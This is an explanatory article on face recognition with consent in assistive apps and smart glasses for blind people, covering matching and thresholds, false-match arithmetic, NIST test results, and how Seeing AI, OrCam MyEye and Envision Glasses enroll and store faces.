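# Recognizing known faces with consent in apps and smart glasses for blind people

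## How a device recognizes a known face, and whose consent is involved

Some phone apps and smart glasses for blind and low-vision people can name the people in front of the camera if the user has already saved their faces. The feature is meant for everyday situations, such as when a blind man walks into a room where a dozen people are talking and wants to know which of his friends are there. A sighted guest could look around, but a blind guest has to wait until he hears a voice he knows, ask aloud, or hope that his friends come over and say who they are.

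A general vision assistant, an AI model that answers questions about pictures, can tell him how many people are in the room, where they stand, and who has a red jacket on. If he asks for their names, it will usually decline. Many assistants follow a blanket refusal, a rule that they never name a real person from the face, whoever asks and whoever is in the picture. The argument for the rule is that the company behind the assistant receives only a photograph and a question, and can't tell from them whether the person asking is a guest at a party or a man who has followed a woman home and wants her name. With a rule that has no exceptions, the company doesn't have to make that judgment, but blind people go without information that everyone else in the room already has.

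Stranger lookup is the other extreme. A service compares a face with a huge collection of pictures, many of them gathered from the web, and returns whatever the matching pictures link to. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, lists PimEyes, Eyematch.ai and Lenso.ai as examples of face search. The talk's sample gallery (the set of saved faces that software compares with a new one) includes a LinkedIn portrait, a face from a conference slide and a guest at a royal wedding.

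Enrollment means saving a person's face and name so a device can recognize them later. The user of an assistive app might enroll fifty people. The device says a person's name when one of them comes into view, and it should stay silent for anybody else because it has no name saved for them. Stranger lookup can use the same matching software, but its gallery of saved faces differs in how many people are in it, who put them there, and whether anyone asked them.

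### From camera frame to spoken name

The device first detects faces by finding each one in a camera frame and drawing a box around it, without identifying the person. *Accessing Passersby Proxemic Signals through a Head-Worn Camera* (Lee, Sato and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype for blind users in which smart glasses took one picture a second and sent it to a server, where a detector trained on 393,703 faces looked for passersby. Even without identifying anyone, the software could use the box's height to estimate how far away a person was, and its position to estimate whether they were to the left, in the middle or to the right. But the blind participants' head movements sometimes left a face out of the frame, especially when the other person was near, so the software couldn't detect it.

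Next the software crops each face and aligns it, rotating and scaling the picture so that the eyes and mouth fall in standard positions. This removes some of the variation caused by head tilt and distance.

A neural network then turns the aligned picture into a faceprint, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that engineers also call a template or an embedding. They train the network on many photographs of many people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce more similar lists than pictures of different people. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, such as the width of the nose, and are useful only for comparing one faceprint with another.

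A common measure for that comparison is cosine similarity. For a new faceprint p and a saved faceprint g:

s(p, g) = (p · g) / (‖p‖ ‖g‖) = Σ pᵢgᵢ / (√Σ pᵢ² × √Σ gᵢ²)

The result runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the angle between the two lists, drawn as arrows, but not on the arrows' lengths. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give 0. The device computes this score for every face in the gallery and keeps the highest.

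The last step before speech is to compare the best similarity score with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the device speaks the name attached to that saved face. Otherwise it says nothing, or "unknown person". In an example from Grother, a search returns candidates with scores such as 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626, and a threshold of 3.0 leaves only the top one. Each developer uses its own scale, so these are not cosine values. For one pair of photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, a 2024 algorithm gave a score of 6803.72 and a 2025 algorithm from another company gave 0.4118, and both counted as strong matches. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret until somebody has measured how often strangers' faces score above it. Grother calls the choice of threshold a policy decision by the system's owner. With assistive glasses the owner will generally be the manufacturer,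 though the choice affects the wearer (the person using the glasses or other worn camera).

In a police search, the software can instead return a list of candidates, whatever their scores, and an investigator compares the pictures. Grother distinguishes this from "lights out" identification, where the system's answer stands without review. Glasses that speak a name are "lights out" systems, and a blind wearer usually cannot check the answer by eye. Participants in the study by Lee and colleagues had a similar worry about the prototype's visual estimates in general, because they had no guaranteed way to catch some of the errors. But a name is easier to check than a distance, because the wearer can say it and listen for an answer.

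### Why a room is harder than a phone lock

Unlocking a phone with a face is one-to-one verification. The software compares the face of whoever is holding the phone with a single faceprint, which the owner saved when enrolling. Grother quotes Apple's claim that a random person would unlock someone else's phone about once in a million tries, and its warning that a false match is more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

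The example of the guest at the party requires identification, a search through the whole gallery. The easier form is closed-set identification, in which every face belongs to someone enrolled and the software only has to pick the best candidate. By definition it cannot name an outsider, as *Found a good match* (2018), a study of iris recognition, points out. Open-set identification, the harder form, means searching for a face that may not be in the gallery. *Watchlist Challenge* (2024), a competition in this task, gives three requirements: a known face must score highest against its own saved template, an unknown face must score low against all templates, and anything the detector mistook for a face must count as unknown. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) describes the aim as correctly identifying or ignoring the people in a video.

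Smart glasses have to ignore most of the faces their camera captures. On a walk through a town, nearly every face belongs to a bystander, meaning anyone in view of the camera who has not been enrolled.

### How often a stranger gets a friend's name

A false match occurs when the device announces an enrolled person's name for somebody else. Let f be the false match rate, the chance that one comparison between two different people exceeds the threshold. The chance that a stranger passes one comparison safely is 1 − f. With N people in the gallery, the stranger has to pass N comparisons, and the chance of at least one false match is

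1 − (1 − f)^N

For small values this is close to N times f. Suppose that the wearer has enrolled 50 people and passes 500 strangers a day.

| False match rate f | People in gallery | Chance that a stranger triggers a name | False names per 500 strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50 | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.000001 | 50 | 0.005% | 0.025 (one in 40 days) |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 500 |
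| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 63% | 316 |

Two or three wrong names a day would probably make a wearer distrust the device, but one every 40 days seems tolerable. The lower half of the table shows that, at the same threshold, a large gallery produces far more false matches than a small one. With a million people enrolled, even the stricter setting would name most strangers, usually incorrectly. Operators of large galleries therefore need far stricter thresholds. If the formula held exactly, keeping false matches to 0.3 percent of searches in a gallery of 12 million would require a false match rate of about one in four billion.

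The formula assumes that the N comparisons are independent and that f is the same for all of them, but neither assumption is quite true. A gallery of family and friends includes relatives who look alike, so a stranger who resembles one of them is more likely to resemble another. For a given f, this overlap tends to make the chance of any false match slightly lower than the formula gives. If f is the average over the gallery, that chance is never more than N times f, however dependent the comparisons are.

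The more serious problem is assuming that f, the false match rate, is the same for everyone. Grother shows results for one algorithm at one fixed threshold, comparing men aged 20 to 35. The nominal false match rate was 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. The measured rate was around one in 24,000 for pairs of men from Eastern Europe and around one in 1,550 for pairs from West Africa, a difference that an average over everybody would hide. A device with that algorithm would give a West African wearer, among West African friends and strangers, about fifteen times as many wrong names as it would give a Polish wearer in Poland.

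Relatives are even harder to tell apart. In the same talk, identical twins score above a threshold set for one false match in 10,000, so tightening the threshold to that level does not separate them. Twins, triplets and larger sets made up 3.2 percent of US births in 2022, and an enrolled friend's twin or sister is far more likely than a random stranger to turn up at that friend's party. The false names behind the average of one in 40 days could also all come from a single look-alike who takes the same bus as the user every morning.

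The example also counts each stranger only once, but glasses that take a picture every second have several chances to misidentify someone who stands in view for ten seconds. Because the pictures are similar, the total risk is less than the sum of the risks for each picture. Still, a device that announces a name on the first frame above the threshold will make more mistakes than one that waits until a few frames match the same person.

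### What a stricter threshold costs

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed matches, in which the device fails to recognize an enrolled person who is in view. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) states that as false positives go to zero, the miss rate goes to one, at which point a device would recognize no one.

With good pictures, a strict setting now causes few misses. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, from March 2026, gives results for a newcomer that placed 112th among more than 350 algorithms, well outside the leading group. In one-to-one comparisons of border photographs, it missed 1.08 percent of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, the stricter setting in the example above. Searches of very large galleries can also be accurate. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*,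 a vendor's undated page, reports that the best competitor in NIST's test with 12 million mugshots missed 0.12 percent of enrolled people when 0.3 percent of searches for people not in the gallery gave a false hit. That figure may be a few years old, as Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported 99.88 percent correct matches for the company Idemia in February 2023. Its successor in name, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), says that its latest entry made over 40 percent fewer identification errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry.

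People face the camera for a mugshot, but at a party they turn away, laugh and stand against windows. NIST's video tests come closer to what a wearer's camera records. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage, with the threshold set so that each test produced a fixed number of false matches.

| Footage | Gallery size | Minutes of video | False matches allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
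|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 18 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 48 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 600 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 7,995 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 2,883 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Television footage | 935 | 699 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The gains over nine years are large. The remaining errors depend more on the pictures than on the size of the gallery. The worst result comes from a gallery of fewer than a thousand people, tested on television footage in which celebrities often face well away from the camera. The enrolled pictures were not taken under controlled conditions either. A user who enrolls friends from old snapshots is in a similar position.

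These figures probably overstate how well glasses can recognize faces. None of the six sets came from a head-mounted camera. The software ran on server processors, had up to 1.5 seconds for each person in each frame, and could use a whole clip before identifying anyone. The limit of ten false matches in 600 minutes, or one an hour, is also high for someone wearing the glasses.

A fixed threshold can fail badly when image quality drops. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold on clear mugshots and then searched with degraded copies. With faces reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, about five pixels between the eyes, the system recognized fewer than 2 percent of the enrolled people while still rejecting nearly everyone who was not enrolled. Glasses with such a threshold would recognize a friend across a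 table but not across a hall, and the wearer could easily take the glasses' silence to mean that no friend was there.

Poor pictures can also cause false matches. Grother shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels scoring high against a different person, and advises keeping such images out of the network. Whether false matches or missed matches are more common seems to depend on the algorithm and on how the picture is bad. The safe design is to not try to identify faces that are too small or too blurred, and to tell the wearer that someone is there but the device can't identify them.

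Instead of using a threshold, Pangelinan and colleagues run ten separately trained networks and accept a match only if all ten rank the same person first. On the worst pictures, accepted matches were correct at least 97 percent of the time, but all ten networks agreed for under half of the enrolled people. The method would not serve a wearer well by itself. On clear pictures, with the smallest gallery tested (2,500 people), it still accepted about 8 percent of people who were not enrolled, so a wearer who encountered 500 strangers a day would be given about 40 false names. The rate was slightly higher than with larger galleries because a small gallery has fewer wrong faces for the networks to pick from, which makes them more likely to pick the same one. It might be higher still with a gallery of fifty.

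Face recognition also misses more people as their faces change over time. Grother reports that one 2024 algorithm, searching 1.6 million people, missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men whose enrolled photos showed them as young teenagers ten years earlier. A blind grandmother who saves her grandchildren's faces will have to save them again as they grow up.

### The wearer, the enrolled person and the bystander

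Whether such a device works "with consent" depends on whose consent is meant. The wearer, the enrolled person and the bystander each have something different at stake, and one of them may fully agree to a design when the others have not agreed at all.

The wearer's consent is the easiest to get, since the wearer buys the device or installs the app and can read its terms. That consent has to cover the gallery as well as the camera. The gallery lists the people closest to the wearer, with their faces, and the wearer may not want a company to hold it. Whether a company does depends largely on whether the matching happens on the device or on a server. The prototype that Lee and colleagues built sent every picture to a remote computer, which is reasonable in a laboratory but much more to ask of someone who wears the glasses all day.

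An enrolled person consents to a lasting record. Their faceprint stays in the device's gallery until somebody deletes it, and until then the device can announce their presence before they speak. A friend who agrees to this over dinner may be thinking more about similar dinners than about being recognized on a crowded street three years later. To withdraw consent, the friend also needs a way to have the faceprint deleted from a device that belongs to someone else.

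Software has trouble verifying that the friend agreed, because it receives only a picture and a typed name. Grother, writing about impersonation, notes that anyone can easily get a picture of a face from social media, weddings, conferences and company websites, or by taking one in public. The same pictures could be used for enrollment, so an app that accepts stored photographs lets its user enroll someone without their knowledge, which could enable stalking. Requiring a live capture, in which the person faces the camera and turns their head when instructed, makes secret enrollment harder. It shows that the person was present and cooperated, but not what they understood.

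Bystanders' consent is the hardest to obtain, and it is needed even when the gallery is small. Detection locates a face but does not show whether it belongs to a friend. The device can find that out only by computing a faceprint and comparing it with the gallery, so it cannot skip people who are not enrolled. Even if the wearer has enrolled only one friend, the device must scan every usable face in view. In the example of 50 enrolled people and 500 strangers, the device makes at least 500 faceprints of strangers and 25,000 comparisons a day to determine that none of the strangers is enrolled.

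A designer can limit the effect on strangers by having the device process faces locally, erase each unmatched faceprint at once, run only when the wearer presses a button, and skip distant faces. A stranger's faceprint may then exist for only a fraction of a second, whereas a system that keeps faceprints can be used to look up later who was where. (Whether the law still counts such a brief faceprint as biometric data is a separate question.) Even with these measures, the device scans people who were never asked. Lee and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, write that bystanders tend to be amicable toward assistive uses of wearable cameras, especially when the data are neither sent to servers nor stored. This is some evidence that many people would agree, and it gives designers a reason to keep the processing on the device, but it does not replace the consent of a particular passerby,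 who may not even notice the camera.

An assistant that refuses to name anyone does not necessarily protect bystanders, because it may still send a picture of the whole room to a company's servers in order to describe it. Glasses that store the faces of fifty friends and recognize them locally could name those friends without any stranger's picture leaving the device.

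## Seeing AI: saving friends' faces in a phone app

Seeing AI is a free phone app from Microsoft that describes text, objects and people to blind users. If a user has saved a friend's face, the app says the friend's name when the friend appears in the camera's view.

According to *Seeing AI*, Microsoft's page on the project's history, the project started in early 2014, when the data scientist Anirudh Koul noticed that his grandfather, who was losing his sight, could not recognize him on Skype. Koul's first phone prototype wasn't accurate enough. A year later, after Microsoft researchers had made large advances in image recognition, he recruited colleagues for a company hackathon. Their project won several awards, and four of the team got full-time funding to continue it in 2016.

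Microsoft released Seeing AI for iPhone on 12 July 2017. The launch announcement, *Seeing AI App is Now Available in the iOS app store*, lists six countries and four main functions, including recognizing people by their faces. The app has a separate mode, or "channel", for each kind of task, including a Person channel for people. At first, users had to open a menu to save a face. In 2019 the project's lead, Saqib Shaikh, announced in *What's new with Seeing AI* that face recognition had moved to the Person channel's main screen. Blind users often go through a phone's controls one at a time with a screen reader, which speaks each one aloud, so a shorter route to a function helps them more than it helps sighted users. An Android version followed in December 2023, in 18 languages (Microsoft, *Seeing AI App Launches on Android*).

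### Saving a face and hearing the name

A blind user first has to get the other person into the picture. James Fala, who works in technology training at Lighthouse Guild, an organization for people with vision loss, demonstrates this in an undated tutorial. When he points the phone at a colleague, the app says, "One face, near center, five feet away." If the app says "near top edge" instead, the user can tilt the phone up until the face is closer to the center.

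To save the colleague, the user presses a plus button, takes three photos of her and enters her name. Fala advises good lighting and standing close. The next time she comes into view in the Person channel, the app says her name instead of "one face".

Newer versions have three tabs at the bottom of the screen, labeled Read, Describe and More. In The Chicago Lighthouse's *Seeing AI Tips for Voice Over Users*, the user opens the Describe tab, listens for whether the person is centered, and taps a person icon to teach the app the face. *Seeing AI*, a web guide for people who use Apple's screen reader, describes a Face Recognition button in the same tab. Hadley's *Exploring the App*, an audio lesson, lists the Person channel under More. All three guides include face recognition, but the button has evidently moved between versions.

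The app's early help text suggested that users ask their friends to take the three photos themselves, and the enrollment screen opened with the front camera on. A sighted friend can easily aim a selfie, and a friend who holds the phone is more likely to understand what the photos are for. But the user could switch to the back camera and take the photos without handing over the phone.

A 2026 user review reproduced in ClickYourApp's *Seeing AI* complains that the app can't learn a face from existing photos. If that is right, a user can't simply load a picture from someone's social media page. But Fala's tutorial doesn't show the app checking whether the camera is pointed at a live person or at a photograph on another screen.

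The three photos presumably give the app several views of the same face. If it compares every new face with each photo separately, a user with 50 friends has 150 saved faceprints and could expect up to three times as many false matches. In the earlier example, with 500 strangers a day and a false match rate of one in a million, the app could give a wrong name about every 13 days instead of every 40. But someone who has to take out a phone and open the Person channel will scan far fewer than 500 strangers a day.

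Microsoft's *Seeing AI User Manual* (2024) never mentions faces, so it gives no false match rate for them. It warns in general terms that the app's outputs are "probabilistic" and that their accuracy varies with where and how someone uses the app. A blind user has to try the app on friends to learn how far to trust the names it speaks.

The phone is also awkward to use at a party. The user has to hold it up and sweep it around the room, and may have a cane in the other hand. One App Store reviewer asked for the same functions in glasses for roughly this reason. But a raised phone does let bystanders see that someone is pointing a camera at them.

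### What the app reports about a stranger

The Person channel also describes people the user has not saved. While the camera is running, it gives the number of faces, where they are and how far away they are. If the user takes a photo, it adds guesses about the person. In Fala's demonstration these were "32-year-old man with brown hair and a beard, looking neutral" and "21-year-old woman with brown hair, looking neutral". The format of these descriptions has changed little since the launch, when Eadicicco (2017) reported on a demo video in which the app described a smiling woman as a "28 year old female". An exact age sounds more certain than an estimate from one photo can be.

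It is less clear how much of this remains in the current version. In April 2024, Microsoft's App Store listing, *Seeing AI*, still included estimates of age, gender and expression among the app's features. In July 2024, the British charity Guide Dogs warned in its review, *Seeing AI*, that the app's guess at somebody's age "might lead to an awkward moment". The guides to the three-tab layout explain how to reach face recognition but don't mention age or gender estimates. The assistive technology database EASTIN lists the app as able to describe people and save them by name, but doesn't specify what the descriptions contain.

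Microsoft has continued to update the app. Version 5.6.1 came out in September 2025 with bug fixes, and AppFollow's *Seeing AI*, a page of app store data, shows an iPhone update on 9 March 2026. The app can therefore very probably still save faces and report positions. It estimated age, gender and expression until at least mid-2024, but there is no firm evidence that it still does.

### Where the photos and faceprints are

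The app seems to match faces on the phone, or at least it did in the early years. Digital Trends reported at the launch that the app did everything locally except describing scenes and reading handwriting, which needed a data connection. In his 2019 post, Shaikh wrote that the app used "on-device facial-recognition technology". He was referring to describing people's appearance and mood rather than naming them, but an app that analyzes faces on the phone could well compare them there too.

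To recognize a friend later, the app has to keep either a faceprint or the photos needed to compute one. Neither Shaikh's post nor the manual states whether these stay only on the phone, whether the app keeps the three photos once it has the faceprints, or whether a backup carries the faces over to a new phone. The privacy label in the App Store, based on information from Microsoft, lists identifiers, usage data and diagnostics as data the app may collect, none of them linked to the user's identity. It doesn't list photos or faceprints, which would fit either an app that keeps faces on the phone or one that sends pictures to a server and deletes them immediately.

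In *apps for blind & privacy*, a thread on a forum for blind users of Apple products, AbleTec (2020) asked Microsoft who could see the data that Seeing AI processes and how long the company kept it. The reply was only a general statement about Microsoft's commitment to privacy, with a pointer to its privacy dashboard. Another user recalled asking a Seeing AI team member at a convention and hearing that Microsoft deletes images immediately after processing. This second-hand answer concerns pictures that users send for description. It can't fully explain what happens to saved faces, because the app must keep some data to recognize people later.

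Microsoft has been more specific about OneDrive, its online file storage, than about Seeing AI. Windows Central's *OneDrive's AI face scanning feature suggests it can only be disabled* quotes a support page stating that OneDrive collects and stores facial scans to group photos by person, and that Microsoft permanently removes the grouping data after a user turns the feature off. A similar statement about Seeing AI would settle most of the questions above.

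By April 2024, in version 5.3, the app had begun to include the names of saved people in its detailed descriptions of photos, which makes the answer less certain still. Scene descriptions needed a data connection at launch. If the detailed ones also come from a server, the phone might match the faces and insert the names into the text that the server returns. It might instead send the names along with the picture, or the server might do the matching. Microsoft did not explain which in its release note.

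A user can test part of this by putting the phone in airplane mode. Another participant in the same forum thread pointed out that the app's short text reader works in that mode, which suggests that it runs on the phone. If the Person channel also names a friend in airplane mode, the phone can match faces without a server. The test would not show whether the app uploads a copy of the face once the connection returns.

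### Microsoft's 2022 restrictions and the exception for accessibility

Microsoft also sells face recognition to other companies through Azure, its cloud computing service. A customer's software sends pictures to Microsoft's models and gets back results such as the position of a face or the person's identity. Hill (2022) reported in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* that activists and academics had complained for years that software said to read age, gender and emotion from faces could be biased, unreliable or invasive. In June 2022 Microsoft acknowledged some of these criticisms and restricted what it sold.

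Under the rules in Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, new customers had to apply for permission to use face recognition and describe what they wanted it for. Existing customers would lose access on 30 June 2023 unless Microsoft had approved their use by then. All customers could still use face detection without applying.

In the second change, Microsoft withdrew the tools that estimated emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers could not use them from 21 June 2022, and existing customers had access until 30 June 2023. Microsoft said that researchers do not agree on what an emotion is, and that the link between facial expression and emotional state does not hold across uses, regions and groups of people. It also cited privacy and the risk that customers would use the estimates to stereotype people, discriminate against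 them or unfairly deny them services.

Seeing AI kept the estimates. Microsoft wrote that they could be valuable in "a set of controlled accessibility scenarios" and that it would keep building them into the app. The exception seems to follow a principle stated by Natasha Crampton, then the company's chief responsible AI officer, that AI systems need to be "appropriate solutions to the problems they are designed to solve" (quoted in Fortune, 2022). On that view, an age estimate might be acceptable for a blind man who wants to know who has sat down beside him, but not for a shop that wants to sort its customers. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* advised people to read the announcement carefully, because it concerned open-ended access for customers and Microsoft had not given up the technology.

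The exception addresses the worry about misuse well, because Seeing AI speaks its estimate to the user and Microsoft controls the rest of the app, so nobody can easily connect the estimate to a hiring system. The scientific objection is harder to answer. If a face is a poor guide to what someone feels, it is just as poor a guide for a blind user, who can't check the estimate by eye. Microsoft could reply that sighted people misread faces too, and that a blind user can weigh the estimate against the person's voice and words. That reply works better for "smiling", which describes a visible expression, than for the mood predictions that Shaikh advertised in 2019.

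### Whether the friend has agreed

The exception concerns descriptions. The 2022 announcement does not discuss what a blind user should tell a friend before saving the friend's face. In Hadley's lesson, the user accepts terms of service and allows camera access when the app first opens. Fala's enrollment steps give the friend nothing to read or accept. The early help text only recommended asking people for permission first.

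Microsoft asks more of businesses that buy its face recognition. In documentation current in June 2026, it tells them to give people conspicuous notice that face recognition is in use, and offers sample wording that discloses that Microsoft may store face templates.

A blind person among friends could reasonably be treated more leniently, because sighted people learn faces without asking and a formal notice at the dinner table would burden only the blind guest. A close friend who helps set up the app has also clearly agreed. The objection is stronger for a colleague or a new acquaintance. Someone who poses for three photos may think they are ordinary photos, since enrollment looks much the same to the person being photographed. The app could easily reduce this problem by announcing aloud, before the first picture, that it is about to save the person's face. PeopleLens, a Microsoft research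 headset, goes further and shows people when it recognizes them.

Even a friend who agreed to be saved may have agreed to less than the app now does. Someone enrolled in 2018 would have expected the app to say their name to the user when they stood in front of the phone. Since version 5.3, the app can also use the saved face to name them in descriptions of photos. The release note lists this as an improvement and does not mention asking the people already saved.

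A friend who changes their mind about being saved depends on the user to delete the entry, and the manual doesn't explain how. In a 2026 review on ClickYourApp, one Android user complained that a deleted face came back. Nobody appears to have confirmed the report, and the cause could be a simple bug or a copy restored from somewhere else. Under the manual, the user is responsible for judging whether using the app could cause "unreasonable harm to the user or others", but a user may not know that the app has restored a deleted face.

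## OrCam MyEye and Envision Glasses: face recognition in dedicated assistive wearables

OrCam MyEye and Envision Glasses put the camera on the wearer's head, so the wearer doesn't have to hold up a phone to find out who is there, as users of Seeing AI do. MyEye is a small device that attaches by a magnet to an ordinary pair of glasses. Amnon Shashua and Ziv Aviram, the founders of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, started its Israeli maker, OrCam, in 2010. Envision grew out of a student's thesis project in the Netherlands and wrote its software for Google Glass, an existing model of smart glasses. Both products read text aloud and can say the names of people the wearer has saved.

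### Saving a face with each device

According to OrCam's instructions, a MyEye wearer enrolls a friend by standing about a meter away, facing them and pressing the device's touch bar for 15 to 30 seconds. The camera takes a series of pictures, with shutter sounds, while the friend talks, slowly turns their head and makes a few expressions. The device can alert the wearer if the friend is off-center, turned away, too close or too far. It cancels the session if it keeps detecting a second face.

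When the wearer lifts the finger, the device asks for the friend's name, records the wearer saying it, and plays it back for confirmation. It replays that recording each time it recognizes the friend, so no one has to type anything. The Blinded Veterans Association's *OrCam VA MyEye Instructions Large Text* (2023), a guide for US veterans, gives almost the same steps.

The wearer can also teach the device a face more quickly by saying "Hey OrCam. Start face learning", in which case it takes only a few pictures. OrCam recommends this for friends who don't wear glasses, and the long press for friends who do, so that the device can get pictures with their glasses on and off.

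MyEye can store 100 faces. According to the MyEye 2 manual, a wearer who reaches the limit may have to delete some before adding more. In the settings menu, the wearer can go through the saved faces one by one and delete a face, record a new name or take a new picture. A blind wearer can do all of this by touch and sound. As with Seeing AI, a person whose face is saved depends on the wearer to delete the entry.

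Envision Glasses wearers save faces through a phone app. According to Envision's support article, they open "Teach Envision" in the app, take five pictures of the person in front of them from different angles and distances, and enter a name. According to an older Envision manual, the glasses can send the phone a notification that opens the right screen, but the user still has to aim the phone at a face, a task the head-worn camera was supposed to remove. The support article mentions a list of saved people, but no limit on their number and no way to delete them.

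| | OrCam MyEye | Envision Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures for enrollment | Worn camera, usually 15–30 seconds at about a meter | Phone camera, five photos |
| Name | Wearer says it aloud | User enters it in the phone app |
| Gallery limit | 100 faces | None given |
| When names are spoken | After a tap, or automatically | While Find People or Explore is running |
| Without internet | Probably still gives names | Beeps for a person but gives no name |
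| Where faces are kept | Probably on the device | Phone app, possibly with a cloud backup |
| Deletion | In the device's settings menu | No steps given |

OrCam's long procedure gives the enrolled person more notice than the other one does. A friend who spends half a minute turning their head on request, and then hears the wearer record their name, will probably realize that the device is learning their face. Five phone pictures, like Seeing AI's three, could pass for ordinary snapshots. OrCam's voice command also requires much less cooperation than its long press. Neither set of instructions includes asking permission or explaining how long the device will keep the face.

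### Where the faces are kept

Several shops advertise MyEye as an offline device. RNIB, a British sight loss charity, says in its shop listing *OrCam MyEye Pro* that the device needs no smartphone or Wi-Fi. Aberystwyth University's *OrCam MyEye Pro* describes it as working "in real-time and offline". New England Low Vision and Blindness, a US dealer, claims in *OrCam MyEye 3 Pro Wearable AI Reading Aid* that the newer model "works entirely offline".

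That last claim is too broad for the whole product line. OrCam writes that some MyEye features run on the device and others use the cloud for heavier processing. It says this while introducing a scene-description feature and doesn't specify where face recognition runs. If the device can name people without a connection, as the shops imply, it must store the gallery and match faces itself. This is the most likely reading, but the evidence for it comes mostly from sellers.

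Offline operation also matters in practice to blind users because connecting a device to Wi-Fi can be difficult. A reviewer for the American Foundation for the Blind had trouble connecting an OrCam to a home network, which required pointing the device at a code on a computer screen.

Envision's user guide is clearer about offline use. Without an internet connection, the glasses can still detect people and beep, but they can't reach the faces saved in the phone app, so the wearer would learn that someone was there but not who. Envision doesn't say in the guide whether the glasses fetch the saved faces and compare them locally or send a picture of the person to a server. If they send pictures, bystanders' pictures would leave the glasses too.

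Envision's terms of service allow it to encrypt users' images and back them up in its cloud, and state that the company does not access or review them. The terms refer to images in general, so they probably cover enrollment photos too. Under Envision's *Data Sharing Consent*, the app asks users whether they will share anonymized usage data to improve its AI, and they can turn sharing off later. Both documents let only the user accept or refuse, not the friend in the five enrollment photos.

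### What changes when the camera is worn

A wearer can keep one hand on a cane and the other free for a handshake. In Lighthouse Guild's *The Paradigm Shift in Innovation*, Envision's founder, Karthik Mahadevan, calls the head "a very good pointing unit" because people can easily turn it toward whatever interests them. Blind participants in the study by Lee and colleagues found the prototype glasses easy to use because they did not have to aim a camera, though the camera still missed some faces.

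The larger change is that the wearer can hear a name without asking. OrCam offers three settings. In manual mode, the device checks for faces when the wearer taps it. In automatic mode, it announces only enrolled people, without a tap. In fully automatic mode, it also announces people who aren't enrolled, describing them as a child, a young man or woman, a man or woman, or several people.

The wearer also chooses how long the device waits before it repeats a name, from 5 seconds to 10 minutes. With a 5-second wait, someone having dinner with one friend could hear that friend's name up to twelve times a minute, while with a 10-minute wait, the device might not announce a friend who comes back to the table after eight minutes away. The best setting probably depends on whether the wearer is sitting with company or walking through an office.

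Whether the device is in manual or automatic mode matters much more to bystanders than which of the two automatic modes it uses. Both automatic modes scan the same faces and differ only in what the wearer hears. In manual mode, the wearer might cross a station without using face recognition at all.

Wearers of Envision Glasses choose when to start and stop scanning for people, using either Find People or Explore, which also announces objects. While either is running, the glasses scan a video feed, beep when they detect someone and give the person's direction as on a clock face, so "2 o'clock" means ahead and to the right. Envision suggests using Find People to look for friends, family or colleagues in a public space.

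### How often the names are right

Neither company's instructions for saving faces include an error rate. OrCam's advice suggests that its software works best with good lighting, a distance of about a meter during enrollment, and one face at a time. If the device fails to recognize someone, OrCam tells the wearer to enroll that person again. The American Foundation for the Blind, in a review of Envision Glasses, says that a user can teach the app to find a spouse in a large gathering. That describes the feature's purpose but not how often it would succeed, for example at five meters in a dim hall.

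Lee and colleagues used their own face recognizer in an experiment with ten blind and forty sighted participants in a 20-meter corridor. They trained it on 144 photos of five laboratory members, nearly 29 per person, whereas Envision uses five per person. The result can't be applied to either product.

A buyer should ask how often the device gives a stranger the name of someone the wearer knows. In the earlier example, the wearer passes 500 strangers a day and the false match rate is one in a million. A full MyEye gallery of 100 faces would then produce a false name about every 20 days. If the device compared ten views of each person separately, it could produce one every two days. Both the false match rate and the ten views are assumptions. A test of the real device would have to count wrong names as well as missed friends, at several distances and in ordinary indoor light.

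### Price, availability and competition from ordinary glasses

RNIB charges £3,700 for the MyEye Pro, or £4,440 with sales tax, which blind people in Britain do not have to pay on such products. RNIB's *Orcam MyEye Smart* lists a cheaper model, at £2,700 before tax, that lacks the Pro's "advanced features", which apparently include face recognition.

For a time it looked as though MyEye would disappear. Globes' *OrCam to halt developing visual aid devices* reported in July 2024 that OrCam would stop developing visual aids and concentrate on hearing devices. OrCam said language models had become so good at processing images that further development was redundant. CTech's *OrCam closing glasses department, cutting dozens of jobs* added that AI on smartphones had hurt the company's results. An earlier CTech report, *OrCam cuts almost half of workforce in second round of layoffs*, gave a different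 cause, a sharp fall in sales to Arab countries. Both explanations could be true, but competition from AI was the more flattering one for a company about to change direction. In *Orcam Changes Direction & More AppleVis Reaction*, the hosts of Double Tap, a podcast on blindness technology, took the news as the end of MyEye Pro.

In August 2026, OrCam still offered the MyEye 2 Pro and MyEye 3 Pro on its website, *Empowering Accessibility with AI*, and promised continued support, manufacturing and research. It lists real-time face recognition among the MyEye 3 Pro's functions. RNIB's trade shop also had the MyEye Pro in stock in June 2026. Buyers can therefore still get the feature, but the 2024 cuts give them reason to ask how long OrCam will maintain it.

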